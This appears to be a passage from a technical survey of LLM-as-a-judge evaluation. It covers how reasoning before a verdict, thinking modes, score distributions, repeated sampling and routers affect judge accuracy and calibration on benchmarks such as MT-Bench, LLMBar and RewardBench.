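MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, coding and mathematics. Zheng and colleagues built it to test chatbots, with GPT-4 as the main judge. They noticed that GPT-4 often accepted wrong answers to elementary mathematics questions, including some it could solve when asked separately.

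To find a remedy, they compared three pairwise prompts on ten mathematics questions. The answers came from two weak open models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, making 20 judgments per prompt. A judgment counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

| Prompt | What GPT-4 does before its verdict | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Compares the answers and gives a short explanation | 14 of 20 |
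| Step-by-step | Solves the question, compares both answers with its own and corrects mistakes | 6 of 20 |
| Reference-guided | Compares both answers with a solution it wrote in a separate call | 3 of 20 |

The default prompt also requires an explanation before the verdict. The fall from 14 failures to 6 therefore shows the benefit of solving the problem over only commenting on the answers, and does not measure the benefit of reasoning over no reasoning.

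The test is also very small. The last two prompts differ by only three judgments, and each question counts twice. The count covers only wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted, so a judge that rejected every answer would have had no failures.

### Why a judge repeats the answer's mistake

In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the question is the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The correct total is $280. One answer gave $115 and the other $295. Under the default prompt, GPT-4 began its explanation by calling the $295 answer correct. It then correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but gave their sum as $295. When given only the question, it got $280.

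The prompt put the verdict last, but GPT-4 had in effect given it in the first sentence. The arithmetic that followed ended at the figure GPT-4 had already accepted. Asking for an explanation before the final letter does not guarantee that the judge reasons before it picks an answer.

The step-by-step prompt is meant to prevent this by telling the judge to solve the question independently first, but it did not always work. In another example, the question was how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The solutions run from −14 to 4, so there are 19. Answer A gave 19 without any working. Answer B gave the correct range and listed its first few integers and its last, but put the count at 20. GPT-4 was supposed to solve the problem independently, but it copied B's working almost word for word, including the miscount, and chose B. When GPT-4 solved the problem on its own, it split the problem differently,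 counted 10 integers in one part and 9 in the other, and got 19.

Token-by-token generation is a likely explanation. Language models readily continue a passage the way an earlier copy of it continued, and in GPT-4's prompt, the list of integers it copied was followed by "for a total of 20".

If the judge first solves the question in a separate call that doesn't include the answers, it can't copy a wrong total from them. It then only has to detect that 20 and 19 differ.

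Suppose a judge solves nine in ten questions correctly without seeing the answers it is grading. If it then compares totals accurately, it can pass a wrong answer only on the one question in ten it gets wrong, and only if it made the same mistake. If it sees the answers while solving, its success also depends on how easily a wrong answer misleads it.

Current models would solve these sums easily, so the failure counts do not apply to them. Copying depends less on arithmetic skill, because GPT-4 could already solve both problems alone. A stronger judge could have the same problem on questions nearer the limit of its ability. The later Arena-Hard judge prompt also has the model write its own answer before analysing two responses. Tan and colleagues found that this prompt reached only 56.57% accuracy with GPT-4o on JudgeBench, where guessing would give 50%.

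### Agreement with human preferences

Zheng and colleagues also collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person in 85% of the comparisons where neither declared a tie, while two people agreed with each other in 81%. When ties were included, agreement fell to 66% for GPT-4 and a person and 63% for two people, compared with 33% for random guessing.

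These numbers made model judges look as good as people, partly because the comparison favors GPT-4 in two ways. The 85% leaves out verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, because those counted as ties. Agreement between two individuals is also a low standard. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. When ties were excluded, the majority vote agreed with individual people 90% of the time. Zheng and colleagues treat that as the upper limit for a judge, and GPT-4 was five points below it.

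Agreement also rose with the gap in strength between the models GPT-4 was comparing, from about 70% when they were similar to close to 100% when one was far better.

Zheng and colleagues reported no agreement figure for a judge that gives no explanation, so these results don't show that explaining before the verdict helped. The closest evidence comes from their test of position bias on 80 pairs of very similar answers. They removed the request for an explanation and the warnings about bias from the default prompt. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs with the default prompt and 62.5% with the shortened one, a difference of two pairs.

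When voters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. The voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The test can't establish whether the explanations pointed out things the voters had missed or were simply persuasive.

### Reasoning about attractive wrong answers

The prompt comparison on LLMBar was an early case in which judging steps made verdicts worse. For many of LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the researchers produced the failing answer by giving a stronger model a similar but different instruction. A judge therefore has to notice that the better-written answer follows the wrong instruction.

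*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* reports results for GPT-4 with several prompts. Every prompt in the table includes a few general rules, such as prioritizing faithful execution of the instruction. The adversarial figures are averages over four subsets.

| Prompt | Accuracy, natural pairs | Accuracy, adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 95.5% | 80.8% |
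| Short reasoning, then verdict | 94.5% | 76.6% |
| Criteria written first by GPT-4 | 93.0% | 82.0% |
| Reference answer written first by GPT-4 | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| Criteria and reference answer | 96.0% | 82.8% |

Reasoning lowered accuracy on all four adversarial subsets and made GPT-4 less consistent when the answers swapped places. The researchers observed that the written reasoning often favoured the answer with the better surface qualities. A polished answer gives the judge more merits to list, and as in the car example, the judge can list real merits without testing what is wrong with the answer.

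The rules raised accuracy much more than any kind of generated text did. Without them, immediate verdicts were right on 73.1% of the adversarial pairs, so a few sentences of guidance added nearly eight points. Criteria and reference answers added at most two more points, or about six of the 319 pairs.

Those small gains fit the MT-Bench result. GPT-4 wrote the criteria and the reference answer from the instruction, before it compared the two outputs, but it wrote its reasoning after it was given both outputs. In both studies, GPT-4 did best when it wrote something to compare the answers with before it was given them. The advantage over an immediate verdict was slight on LLMBar, though, and may not hold for other models or tasks.

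### Twenty datasets and nine models

The studies described so far each used one or two kinds of task, and mostly one model. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. Their benchmark, JUDGE-BENCH (unrelated to JudgeBench), combines 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already judged. The tasks include rating translations, summaries, recipes and conversations, spotting ungrammatical or toxic sentences, and checking chains of reasoning.

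The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and several sizes of Llama, Mixtral and Command R. Where possible, they gave each model the human raters' instructions. The standard prompt added "Do not explain your answer", which makes it a true immediate-verdict prompt. The step-by-step version replaced this with "Let's think step by step" and a fixed closing sentence for the verdict, and allowed up to 1,000 tokens. The researchers compared the two prompts on nine of the models.

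Step-by-step prompting improved agreement with people for some models on some datasets, but not reliably. The table shows agreement on three datasets that were difficult for the models, with the score for immediate verdicts before each arrow and the score for step-by-step verdicts after it. The first row uses Cohen's kappa and the other two use Spearman's rho.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
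|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot replies, expert labels | 0.01 → −0.07 | −0.13 → −0.26 | −0.11 → −0.02 |
| English to German translation | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.17 → 0.20 |
| Chinese to English translation | 0.02 → 0.13 | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.16 |

Six of the nine figures rose and three fell. The clearest gains were the smallest model's on translation, where its correlation with human ratings still stayed below 0.2. Giving that model four rated examples instead of asking it to reason worked slightly better, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.15. On the safety dataset, Llama 3.1 70B already did worse than chance, and it agreed with the experts even less when it reasoned. The models tended to choose "unsafe" or "unsure" over "safe", and a general instruction to think gives a judge no information about how experts separate those labels.

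The task mattered far more than the prompt. When GPT-4o gave its verdict immediately, its kappa was 0.84 on LLMBar's natural pairs and −0.24 on one of the safety datasets. On SummEval, the open model Mixtral 8x22B reached an average rho of 0.54 using only the human raters' instructions, without generated steps or probability weighting. That is close to G-Eval's result with GPT-4, although the two studies may have calculated their averages differently.

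JUDGE-BENCH tested a generic request for reasoning on models from 2024. It did not test a prompt that makes the judge solve the problem first, or one with steps written for a particular task, so its results don't show whether those would have done better. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human labels for the specific task before relying on it. A developer considering judging steps can do this by running the judge on the same labelled items with and without the steps.

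## How reasoning narrows a judge's scores

Judges are usually compared with and without step-by-step reasoning by the verdicts they print. A printed score of 7 does not show whether 8 was nearly as likely. That information is in the judgment distribution, the probabilities a judge assigns to each possible score or choice. Reasoning before the verdict tends to concentrate this distribution on one value. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that this concentration often makes scores less accurate, although some small judges did much worse without the reasoning.

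### Mode and mean

A program can reduce a distribution of scores to one number in two ways. The mode is the most likely score, which is what a judge prints if the software always picks the most probable token. The mean is the probability-weighted average that G-Eval used. In this invented example, the two methods lead to different conclusions:

| | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
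| Answer A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.4 |
| Answer B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 7 | 6.6 |

As with the two summaries in the G-Eval example, the modes tie but the means differ, here by 0.8 in favour of A.

Using the mean score instead of the mode can also reverse which answer is preferred. Suppose a judge gives one answer an 8 with probability 0.55 and a 3 with probability 0.45, perhaps because the answer may contain a serious error. It gives a second answer a 7 with probability 1. The first answer has the higher mode (8 versus 7) but the lower mean (5.75 versus 7).

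Wang, Zhang and Choi tested both methods on answer pairs from RewardBench and MT-Bench. Their four judges included GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus-2-7B, a small open model trained for grading. They used pointwise scoring and two pairwise formats. In pairwise scoring, the judge scores both answers in one prompt, and in pairwise ranking, it chooses between them without scoring them.

Researchers ran each format with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. The mean of the judge's scores was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons.

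The mean also has an advantage with newer small models. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested six open judges, including Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, on tasks such as summarization and translation. The mean correlated better with human scores than the mode did in most runs. They excluded runs in which a judge gave every item the same score, because rank correlation is then undefined. They did not test whether reasoning changes the result.

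### What a brief explanation does to the spread

When Wang, Zhang and Choi used mean scores, immediate verdicts beat explained ones in 30 of 40 scoring comparisons. The comparisons share judges and test items, so they are not independent, and the count does not show how large the differences were. Still, if explanations generally improved scoring, the explained verdicts should have won most of the comparisons.

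The researchers also measured the standard deviation of the scores, which shows how widely a judge spreads its probability. It fell for both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B when the judge wrote an explanation before scoring. For answer A in the table above, the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49. If an explanation moved the probabilities to 0.95 for a 7 and 0.05 for an 8, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.22 and the mean would drop from 7.4 to 7.05. The same shift for answer B would raise its mean to 6.95. The gap between the two means would shrink from 0.8 to 0.1, so small errors in the probabilities could easily reverse the answers' order.

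Wang, Zhang and Choi explain this as a sharpening of the distribution. By the time the judge reaches the score, it has written out one line of reasoning, and the score probabilities no longer reflect its earlier uncertainty. A judge that has just written "correct, but the explanation is thin" will give a score that fits those words, even if it could easily have written a different remark.

The probability of a score, taken over everything the judge might write first, is

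P(score | prompt) = Σ P(steps | prompt) × P(score | prompt, steps)

where the sum runs over all possible reasoning texts. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) splits accordingly:

total variance = average variance within one reasoning text + variance between the means of different texts

A program that reads the score probabilities after a single explanation misses the variation between explanations. Suppose that in 60% of runs the judge comments on answer A's thin explanation and puts nearly all the probability on 7, and in the other 40% it comments on the clear layout and puts nearly all the probability on 8. The total standard deviation is still 0.49, but it is close to zero after any one explanation, because nearly all the uncertainty is about which explanation the judge will write.

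Narrowing is sometimes justified. In the car example, a judge that has not done the calculation might reasonably split its probability between pass and fail. Once it has worked out that the average speed is 48 km/h, it should put nearly all the probability on fail. Narrowing is harmful when the judge becomes more certain without learning anything new, which can easily happen if it only comments on an answer's style. The explanations in this experiment were brief, so the result may not apply to a judge that solves the problem or checks a source before scoring.

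The comparison also used mean scores. Many graders, including the sample code and default prompts described earlier, keep only the printed score. This discards the spread under either prompt, and with it the advantage that immediate verdicts had here.

### Small judges that needed the reasoning

Small models showed the opposite result in pairwise ranking. Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4% when it gave no explanation. Using the whole distribution cannot correct a judge like this, because the distribution favours the wrong answers.

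The small judges may have struggled with immediate rankings because they had to compare two answers before writing their first token. Prometheus-2-7B's fall may also be partly due to its training, which taught it to write feedback before a verdict.

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that small judges did not need to write an explanation if they scored both answers in one prompt instead of choosing between them. Scoring may help because it divides the comparison into two smaller decisions, and the judge can consider the first score when it writes the second. A developer with a small judge therefore has at least two options to test: choosing between the answers with an explanation, and scoring both without one.

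### Overconfident labels in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had encountered the same narrowing in *Constitutional AI* (2022), when they used a judge to label training data. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness, so they gave a language model a conversation, two possible responses and a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful response. They rescaled the model's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" to add up to 1 and used them as training labels for a preference model, which learns to score responses. Its scores then guided the assistant's training.

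Without reasoning, the labels were fairly well calibrated, so when the judge gave a probability of 0.7, it was right about 70% of the time. Keeping these graded labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1.

The researchers then had the judge begin with "Let's think step-by-step". The judge usually stated which response was better while reasoning, so the probabilities that followed were nearly always close to 0 or 1. They were also poorly calibrated. Assistants trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses.

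To remedy this, the team clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. Based on a qualitative assessment of the trained assistants' responses, clamping to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and clamping to between 40% and 60% helped more. The team used the narrower range for its main results.

Such a narrow range could affect training because the labels determine how far apart a preference model should score two responses. The model usually turns the difference d between the two scores into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so to match a label p, it needs a difference of ln(p/(1 − p)).

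| Label | Score difference that matches it |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |

Clamping a label from 0.99 to 0.60 cuts the target difference by more than 90%, but it does not restore the lost uncertainty, because an obvious case labelled 0.99 and a near toss-up labelled 0.95 both become 0.60. The preference model still learns which response the judge preferred, but no longer how strongly.

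On a test set of 438 comparisons, reasoning made the larger models significantly more accurate at choosing the better answer. A judge can therefore become more accurate but worse calibrated, which may be acceptable to a developer who needs only the preferred answer. The assistant trained on clamped labels from step-by-step judging was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on labels without reasoning.

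### Narrowing in newer judges

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested judges from 2023 and 2024, using one prompt and not averaging over many runs. The method also needs token probabilities, which some model providers do not supply.

Later work suggests that narrowing persists in models trained to reason. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B and gpt-oss-120b in thinking mode and report that the verdict's distribution is sharply peaked once the judge has written its reasoning. They also tried weighting each sampled verdict by the probability of the text that produced it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this weighting did worse than a plain majority vote on all six tasks from RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

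When a fact-checking judge concentrates its scores on one verdict, the result can hide evidence on both sides. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four current judges 150 claims that a dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The judges could return "conflicting" and had instructions not to force such cases to one side, but they still returned "supports" or "refutes" for between 21.3% and 48.0% of the claims. For example, a panel of three judges rejected the claim that face masks cause hypoxia with a mean confidence of 0.96, although the evidence included a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by people with lung disease.

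Xu's judges fill in a reasoning field before the verdict field. By then their written reasoning has already reached a verdict, so the probability of the verdict token can't reveal earlier doubt. When Xu asked in a fresh prompt whether the evidence had two sides, two of the judges answered yes for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had made this mistake. But that question points directly to the conflict, so the answers don't prove that the judges had detected it during the original task.

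### Averaging over several reasoning texts

If the judge's uncertainty now lies in which reasoning it writes, a developer can recover some of it by running the judge several times and combining the verdicts. In 2022, Bai and colleagues sampled five reasoning texts for each comparison and averaged the resulting probabilities, which gave a small further gain in accuracy.

The earlier example shows how averaging breaks ties. Suppose answer A gets a 7 in 60% of runs and an 8 in the rest, while B gets a 7 in 60% and a 6 in the rest. With one run for each answer, both get a 7 with probability 0.6 × 0.6, so they tie 36% of the time. With three runs each, the averages tie only if all six scores are 7, which happens less than 5% of the time.

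*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) found a similar pattern in current models. The judges wrote a short explanation and then scored a response from 1 to 10, with thinking mode off. Each of about 1,750 questions from RewardBench 2 had four responses, and the judge succeeded only if it scored the best one higher than the other three.

| | One run | Average of eight runs |
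|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, accuracy | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4, ties | 20.4% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy | 72.3% | 82.7% |

Averaging three runs gave about 70% of the gain. Eight runs cost only about five times as much as one because the provider charged for the input once. Even at temperature 0, which is meant to make the output repeatable, averaging raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%.

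The scores for a given response varied little between runs, with an average standard deviation of about 0.3 points. A response that gets seven 8s and one 9 has roughly that spread, and its average of 8.125 places it above a response that always gets an 8.

Breaking ties probably accounts for much of the gain. The share of ties fell by 15.9 percentage points, and every tie had counted as an error. If most of those ties were between the best response and one other, breaking them at random would have recovered about 8 of the 9.8 points GPT-5.4 gained. Lail and Markham did not test judges that give a verdict immediately, so their results leave open whether reading the mean from a single call without an explanation would have worked as well for less money.

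### Counting votes

For pairwise verdicts, the simplest way to combine runs is a majority vote, but this discards the margin. A vote of 5 to 4 and a vote of 9 to 0 produce the same result. Dadkhahi and colleagues preserved the margin with the formula

s = ½ ln((votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1))

Suppose a judge gives 12 verdicts, three of them ties. A 5–4 split of the rest gives s = 0.09, and a 9–0 split gives s = 1.15. A second quantity tracks the share of ties. The researchers used labelled pairs making up 5% of the data to learn how these two quantities relate to the correct verdict. The program then picks the verdict with the lowest expected error, where choosing the wrong answer counts twice as much as wrongly calling a tie.

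The table shows the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on three RewardBench 2 tasks as the number of runs rose from 4 to 12. The last column shows how often a tie was the correct verdict.

| Task | Majority vote | Calibrated counts | Correct verdict is a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 45.0% → 42.4% | 53.6% → 56.6% | 53.3% |
| Mathematics | 65.8% → 63.5% | 70.9% → 72.3% | 49.8% |
| Precise instruction following | 55.6% → 53.0% | 57.2% → 60.5% | 50.0% |

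More runs made the majority vote slightly worse, probably because extra votes bring the result closer to the judge's most common verdict, which does not help if that verdict is wrong. On factuality, the majority verdict was a tie for only about 6% of pairs.

The calibrated method does better partly because it learns how common ties are in the data. Always answering "tie" would score 53.3% on factuality, only 3.3 points below the calibrated result with 12 runs. On mathematics, the calibrated method beat that baseline by more than 22 points, so it clearly used the judge's votes there.

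For translation, the researchers compared the calibrated judge with eight human raters. They left out one rater at a time and used the majority vote of the other seven as the label. The judge was more accurate than four of the eight raters with two runs, and more accurate than seven with 12 runs.

As with position bias, repeated runs can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measured how well agreement among ten runs predicted accuracy. On JudgeBench, the gap between agreement and accuracy averaged 22 percentage points for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge and 20 for Qwen 32B. The Llama judge tended to be overconfident and the Qwen judge underconfident. On the easier RewardBench, the gaps were only about 4 points.

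Radharapu and colleagues also tried to estimate confidence from a single run. They trained a linear model, called a probe, to predict from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict was correct. On JudgeBench, the probe cut the average gap to 8 points for Llama and 6 for Qwen, with about a tenth of the computation. On RewardBench, it did worse than counting votes, with gaps of 7 and 11 points, because it underestimated how often the judges were right. A probe also needs labelled training data and access to the model's activations, so developers can't use one on judges they can reach only through a provider's interface.

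## The same model judging with and without thinking

Most of the comparisons so far changed the prompt. Some recent models allow a cleaner test, because a developer can switch their thinking mode on or off and leave everything else about the model alone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, did this with three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. The judges compared pairs of answers, and thinking made all three more accurate:

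| Judge | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Tokens with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | about 19 times as many |
| Qwen3 4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | about 6 times as many |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | about 6 times as many |

With thinking off, the judges still wrote a short explanation before giving a verdict, because the prompt asked for one. The experiment therefore measures what long reasoning adds to a short explanation.

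### Gains by type of question

On JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, Zhang and colleagues found that thinking improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding, where it also gave the largest gain per extra token. Gains in safety and general knowledge were small, and thinking sometimes lowered accuracy there.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy by category for small Qwen3 models on RewardBench. The models judged every pair in both orders. Each cell shows accuracy with thinking off, then with thinking on.

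| Category | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0% → 83.0% | 86.5% → 93.0% | 95.1% → 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 44.5% → 46.6% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% → 48.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 84.2% → 87.7% |
| Mathematics and coding | 51.5% → 70.3% | 65.8% → 86.9% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

The average gain from thinking is about 10 points at every size, but the type of question that improves varies with size. The smallest judge improved on ordinary chat and stayed near chance on hard chat. The 4B judge had almost no room to improve on ordinary chat but gained 19 points on hard chat. Thinking seems to help most with questions that are difficult for the judge but within its ability.

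The hard chat result is surprising because most of those pairs come from LLMBar, and short prompted reasoning made GPT-4 less accurate on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. But GPT-4 started from about 81% on those adversarial pairs, so it had more accuracy to lose than Qwen3 4B, which started from 60%. Qwen3 was also trained to reason at length, whereas GPT-4 wrote a few sentences in response to a prompt.

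On safety, a rubric worked better than thinking for the two larger judges, bringing the 4B judge to 95.3% and the 1.7B judge to 84.5%. But the rubrics revealed a lot about the right answers. Jayarao and colleagues used a separate one for each part of the benchmark, and one specified refusal as the correct behaviour. A developer can't write such a rubric without knowing in advance which requests deserve a refusal. Still, the result makes sense because whether a reply is safe enough depends on a policy, and a judge can't work out someone else's policy by thinking longer.

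The overall gain from thinking therefore depends on the mix of questions. Mathematics and coding make up 48% of the RewardBench pairs that Zhang and colleagues used but 26% of their JudgeBench pairs. Someone grading customer-service replies should expect a smaller benefit than either benchmark suggests.

### A verdict that thinking corrected and one that it spoiled

The correct choice in one JudgeBench pair depended on how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 adds an extra factor of 7 because it is 7 × 7, for a total of 8. Answer B missed the extra factor. With thinking off, the judge chose B because B's explanations were more detailed. With thinking on, the judge calculated the total, found B's mistake and correctly chose A.

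In another pair, both answers addressed a multiple-choice medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. Answer A supported option I, and answer B supported option D. With thinking off, the judge chose B, which matched the benchmark's label. With thinking on, it concluded that option I best fit the question, criticized B for not fully explaining why a 128 Hz fork is better than a 256 Hz one, and chose A.

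Zhang and colleagues describe the second kind of failure as reasoning that widens the evaluation and brings in irrelevant considerations. A simpler explanation may be that the thinking judge tried to check the substance in both cases, but relied on a mistaken belief for the medical question. The judge without thinking chose B both times and praised its detail, a habit that happened to give the right verdict on that question.

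This would also explain the pattern across subjects, since a judge can work out the number of factors of 7 from scratch but not a medical fact it never learned.

Thinking often doesn't change the verdict. In a third example, one answer attributed the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The judge correctly chose iron oxide both with and without thinking.

### What thinking costs

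The number of extra tokens used by thinking depends on the material being judged as well as the model. For Qwen3 4B, thinking multiplied the number of tokens by 11.2 on one collection of general instructions and by 3.4 on a safety collection.

Jayarao and colleagues report a much smaller overhead for the same model, between 1.5 and 2.5 times depending on the category. Zhang and colleagues counted only the tokens the judge generated, while Jayarao and colleagues estimated all the computation, including reading the prompt, which takes about the same amount in both modes. On mathematics and coding, the 4B judge needed 7.3 times as much computation for writing when it was thinking, but the total was only 2.45 times as much. Providers usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads, and writing is slower, so a developer's bill and waiting time will probably rise by more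 than the total computation does.

Other ways of spending computation on the 4B judge did less for its average accuracy:

| Addition to the basic prompt | Gain in accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode | 10.5 points | 1.8 times |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 points | 1.4 times |
| Seven judged examples | 4.5 points | 8.2 times |
| Several verdicts combined | 0.9 points | 3 times |

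The figure for the reference answer doesn't include the compute that Claude, a much stronger model, used to write it. Where a reference already exists, giving it to the judge is an alternative to thinking that takes little compute.

### A router that decides when to think

If thinking helps on some pairs and wastes tokens on others, a program could turn it on only where it is likely to help. Jayarao and colleagues compared the 4B judge's verdicts with and without thinking on each pair, which shows how much such a program could achieve.

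| Category | Right in both modes | Right only with thinking | Right only without thinking | Wrong in both modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.4% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Hard chat | 56.3% | 22.5% | 4.0% | 17.3% |
| Safety | 81.5% | 6.2% | 2.7% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics and coding | 79.9% | 16.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

On ordinary chat, thinking corrected 2.7% of verdicts and changed 1.8% from right to wrong. A program that always picked the better mode would need thinking for fewer than 3% of these pairs and would be right on 97.9%. No real program could do that well, partly because the judge's output varies from run to run and some of these differences are due to chance.

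The simplest way to decide when a judge should think is to ask it whether it needs to. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, all three Qwen3 models answered yes for more than 99% of pairs, so accuracy and compute were the same as when the models thought every time.

They trained a router instead. This is a small neural network that chooses a mode before the judge writes anything. Its input is an embedding, a list of numbers that another model produces to represent the question and the two answers. To get training data, the researchers ran the judge in both modes on about 40,000 labelled pairs and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. The router learns to maximise the share of right verdicts while keeping the average cost within a budget. In its simplest form, this amounts to thinking whenever

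p(on) − p(off) > λ × (c(on) − c(off))

Here p is the estimated chance of a correct verdict in each mode, and c is the cost, scaled so that a typical verdict without thinking has c = 1. In routing, λ is the gain in accuracy required for each extra unit of cost. Training raises λ when the average cost is over the budget and lowers it when the average is under.

Suppose λ is 0.02. For a mathematics pair, thinking might raise the chance of a correct verdict from 0.60 to 0.90 and use 8 extra units. The gain of 0.30 exceeds 0.02 × 8 = 0.16, so the router switches thinking on. For a safety pair, thinking might raise the chance from 0.90 to 0.92 and use 3 extra units. The gain of 0.02 is less than 0.02 × 3 = 0.06, so the router leaves thinking off.

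A router trained on one kind of question may do badly on another. To guard against this, the full method gives extra weight during training to pairs on which the router's choices tend to produce wrong verdicts. It can also give extra weight to pairs that take a lot of compute to judge, which makes the router less likely to use too much compute when new questions need longer reasoning.

The table shows results for two related models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged without thinking, and a Llama model trained on reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1 judged with thinking.

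| Method | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never think | 67.3% | 1.00 |
| Think on randomly chosen pairs | 73.0% | 2.44 |
| Router with a budget of 2 | 79.4% | 2.05 |
| Router with a budget of 3 | 80.9% | 2.89 |
| Always think | 79.9% | 4.12 |

With a budget of 3, the router was one point more accurate than thinking every time and cost 30% less. It can be more accurate because it skips thinking in some cases where thinking would turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

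The compute figures count only the judge's tokens and leave out the embedding model, which had 4 billion parameters in the main tests, as many as the middle-sized judge. The special training mattered less than routing itself. With the Qwen3 judges and a budget of 4, the router beat the best of three earlier routing methods by only 0.6 to 1.1 points. A developer without thousands of labelled pairs could start with a cruder rule, such as thinking only on mathematics and code.

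### Consistency is not accuracy

Thinking also made the 4B judge's verdicts more consistent. Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the answers or added irrelevant information, then checked how often the verdict stayed the same. Thinking raised consistency from 83.4% to 91.3% when they swapped the answers, from 86.6% to 91.8% when they added a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer, and from 73.9% to 83.5% when another model had padded the worse answer. In some cases thinking lowered consistency. On hard chat, for example, it fell from 85.7% to 83.7% when the prompt named a supposed author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert.

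*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested how a visible explanation affects 13 judges. The researchers collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had the judges compare every pair in both orders. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy set, and all from Gemini-2.5-Flash in the hard set. The table gives the share of pairs on which a judge's two verdicts conflicted, first with an explanation before the verdict and then without one.

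| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% → 8.2% | 25.0% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% → 15.2% | 43.6% → 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% → 12.9% | 46.7% → 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% → 15.2% | 50.2% → 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% → 18.0% | 41.3% → 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% → 36.4% | 57.3% → 62.5% |

Removing the explanation made 10 of the 13 judges less consistent on the easy set, but only 7 on the hard set. The researchers suggest that weaker models need the explanation and stronger ones can do without it. GPT-4o-mini is an exception, because it is one of the weaker judges but became more consistent without the explanation. Gemini-2.5-Pro has its own thinking step, so it still thought before giving a verdict when the explanation was removed.

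None of these figures measures whether the verdicts were right. A judge that always prefers the longer answer gives the same verdict when the answers swap places, but it is wrong whenever the shorter one is better. Suppose one answer in every pair is better, and a judge's two verdicts conflict on 20% of pairs. Half of its verdicts on those pairs are right. Its verdicts on the other 80% could all be right or all be wrong, so its overall accuracy could be anything from 10% to 90%.

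More consistent judges also tended to be more accurate. Across the 13 judges, the rate of conflicting verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on questions from RewardBench 2. Consistency is a reasonable first test when no labels are available, but a gain in consistency does not prove that an explanation made a particular judge more accurate.

### Training a judge to reason

Qwen3 learned to think mainly by solving problems, and it thinks the same way when it judges. Two projects from 2025 used reinforcement learning to train models on judging itself. In this method, a model writes several outputs for the same prompt, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely.

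Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, built 22,000 pairs of answers for which a program could tell which answer was better, without paying people to label them. About 17,000 pairs started from real requests to chatbots. A model produced the worse answer by altering the request and answering the altered version. The other 5,000 pairs were for mathematics problems, and the worse answer was a solution with the wrong result.

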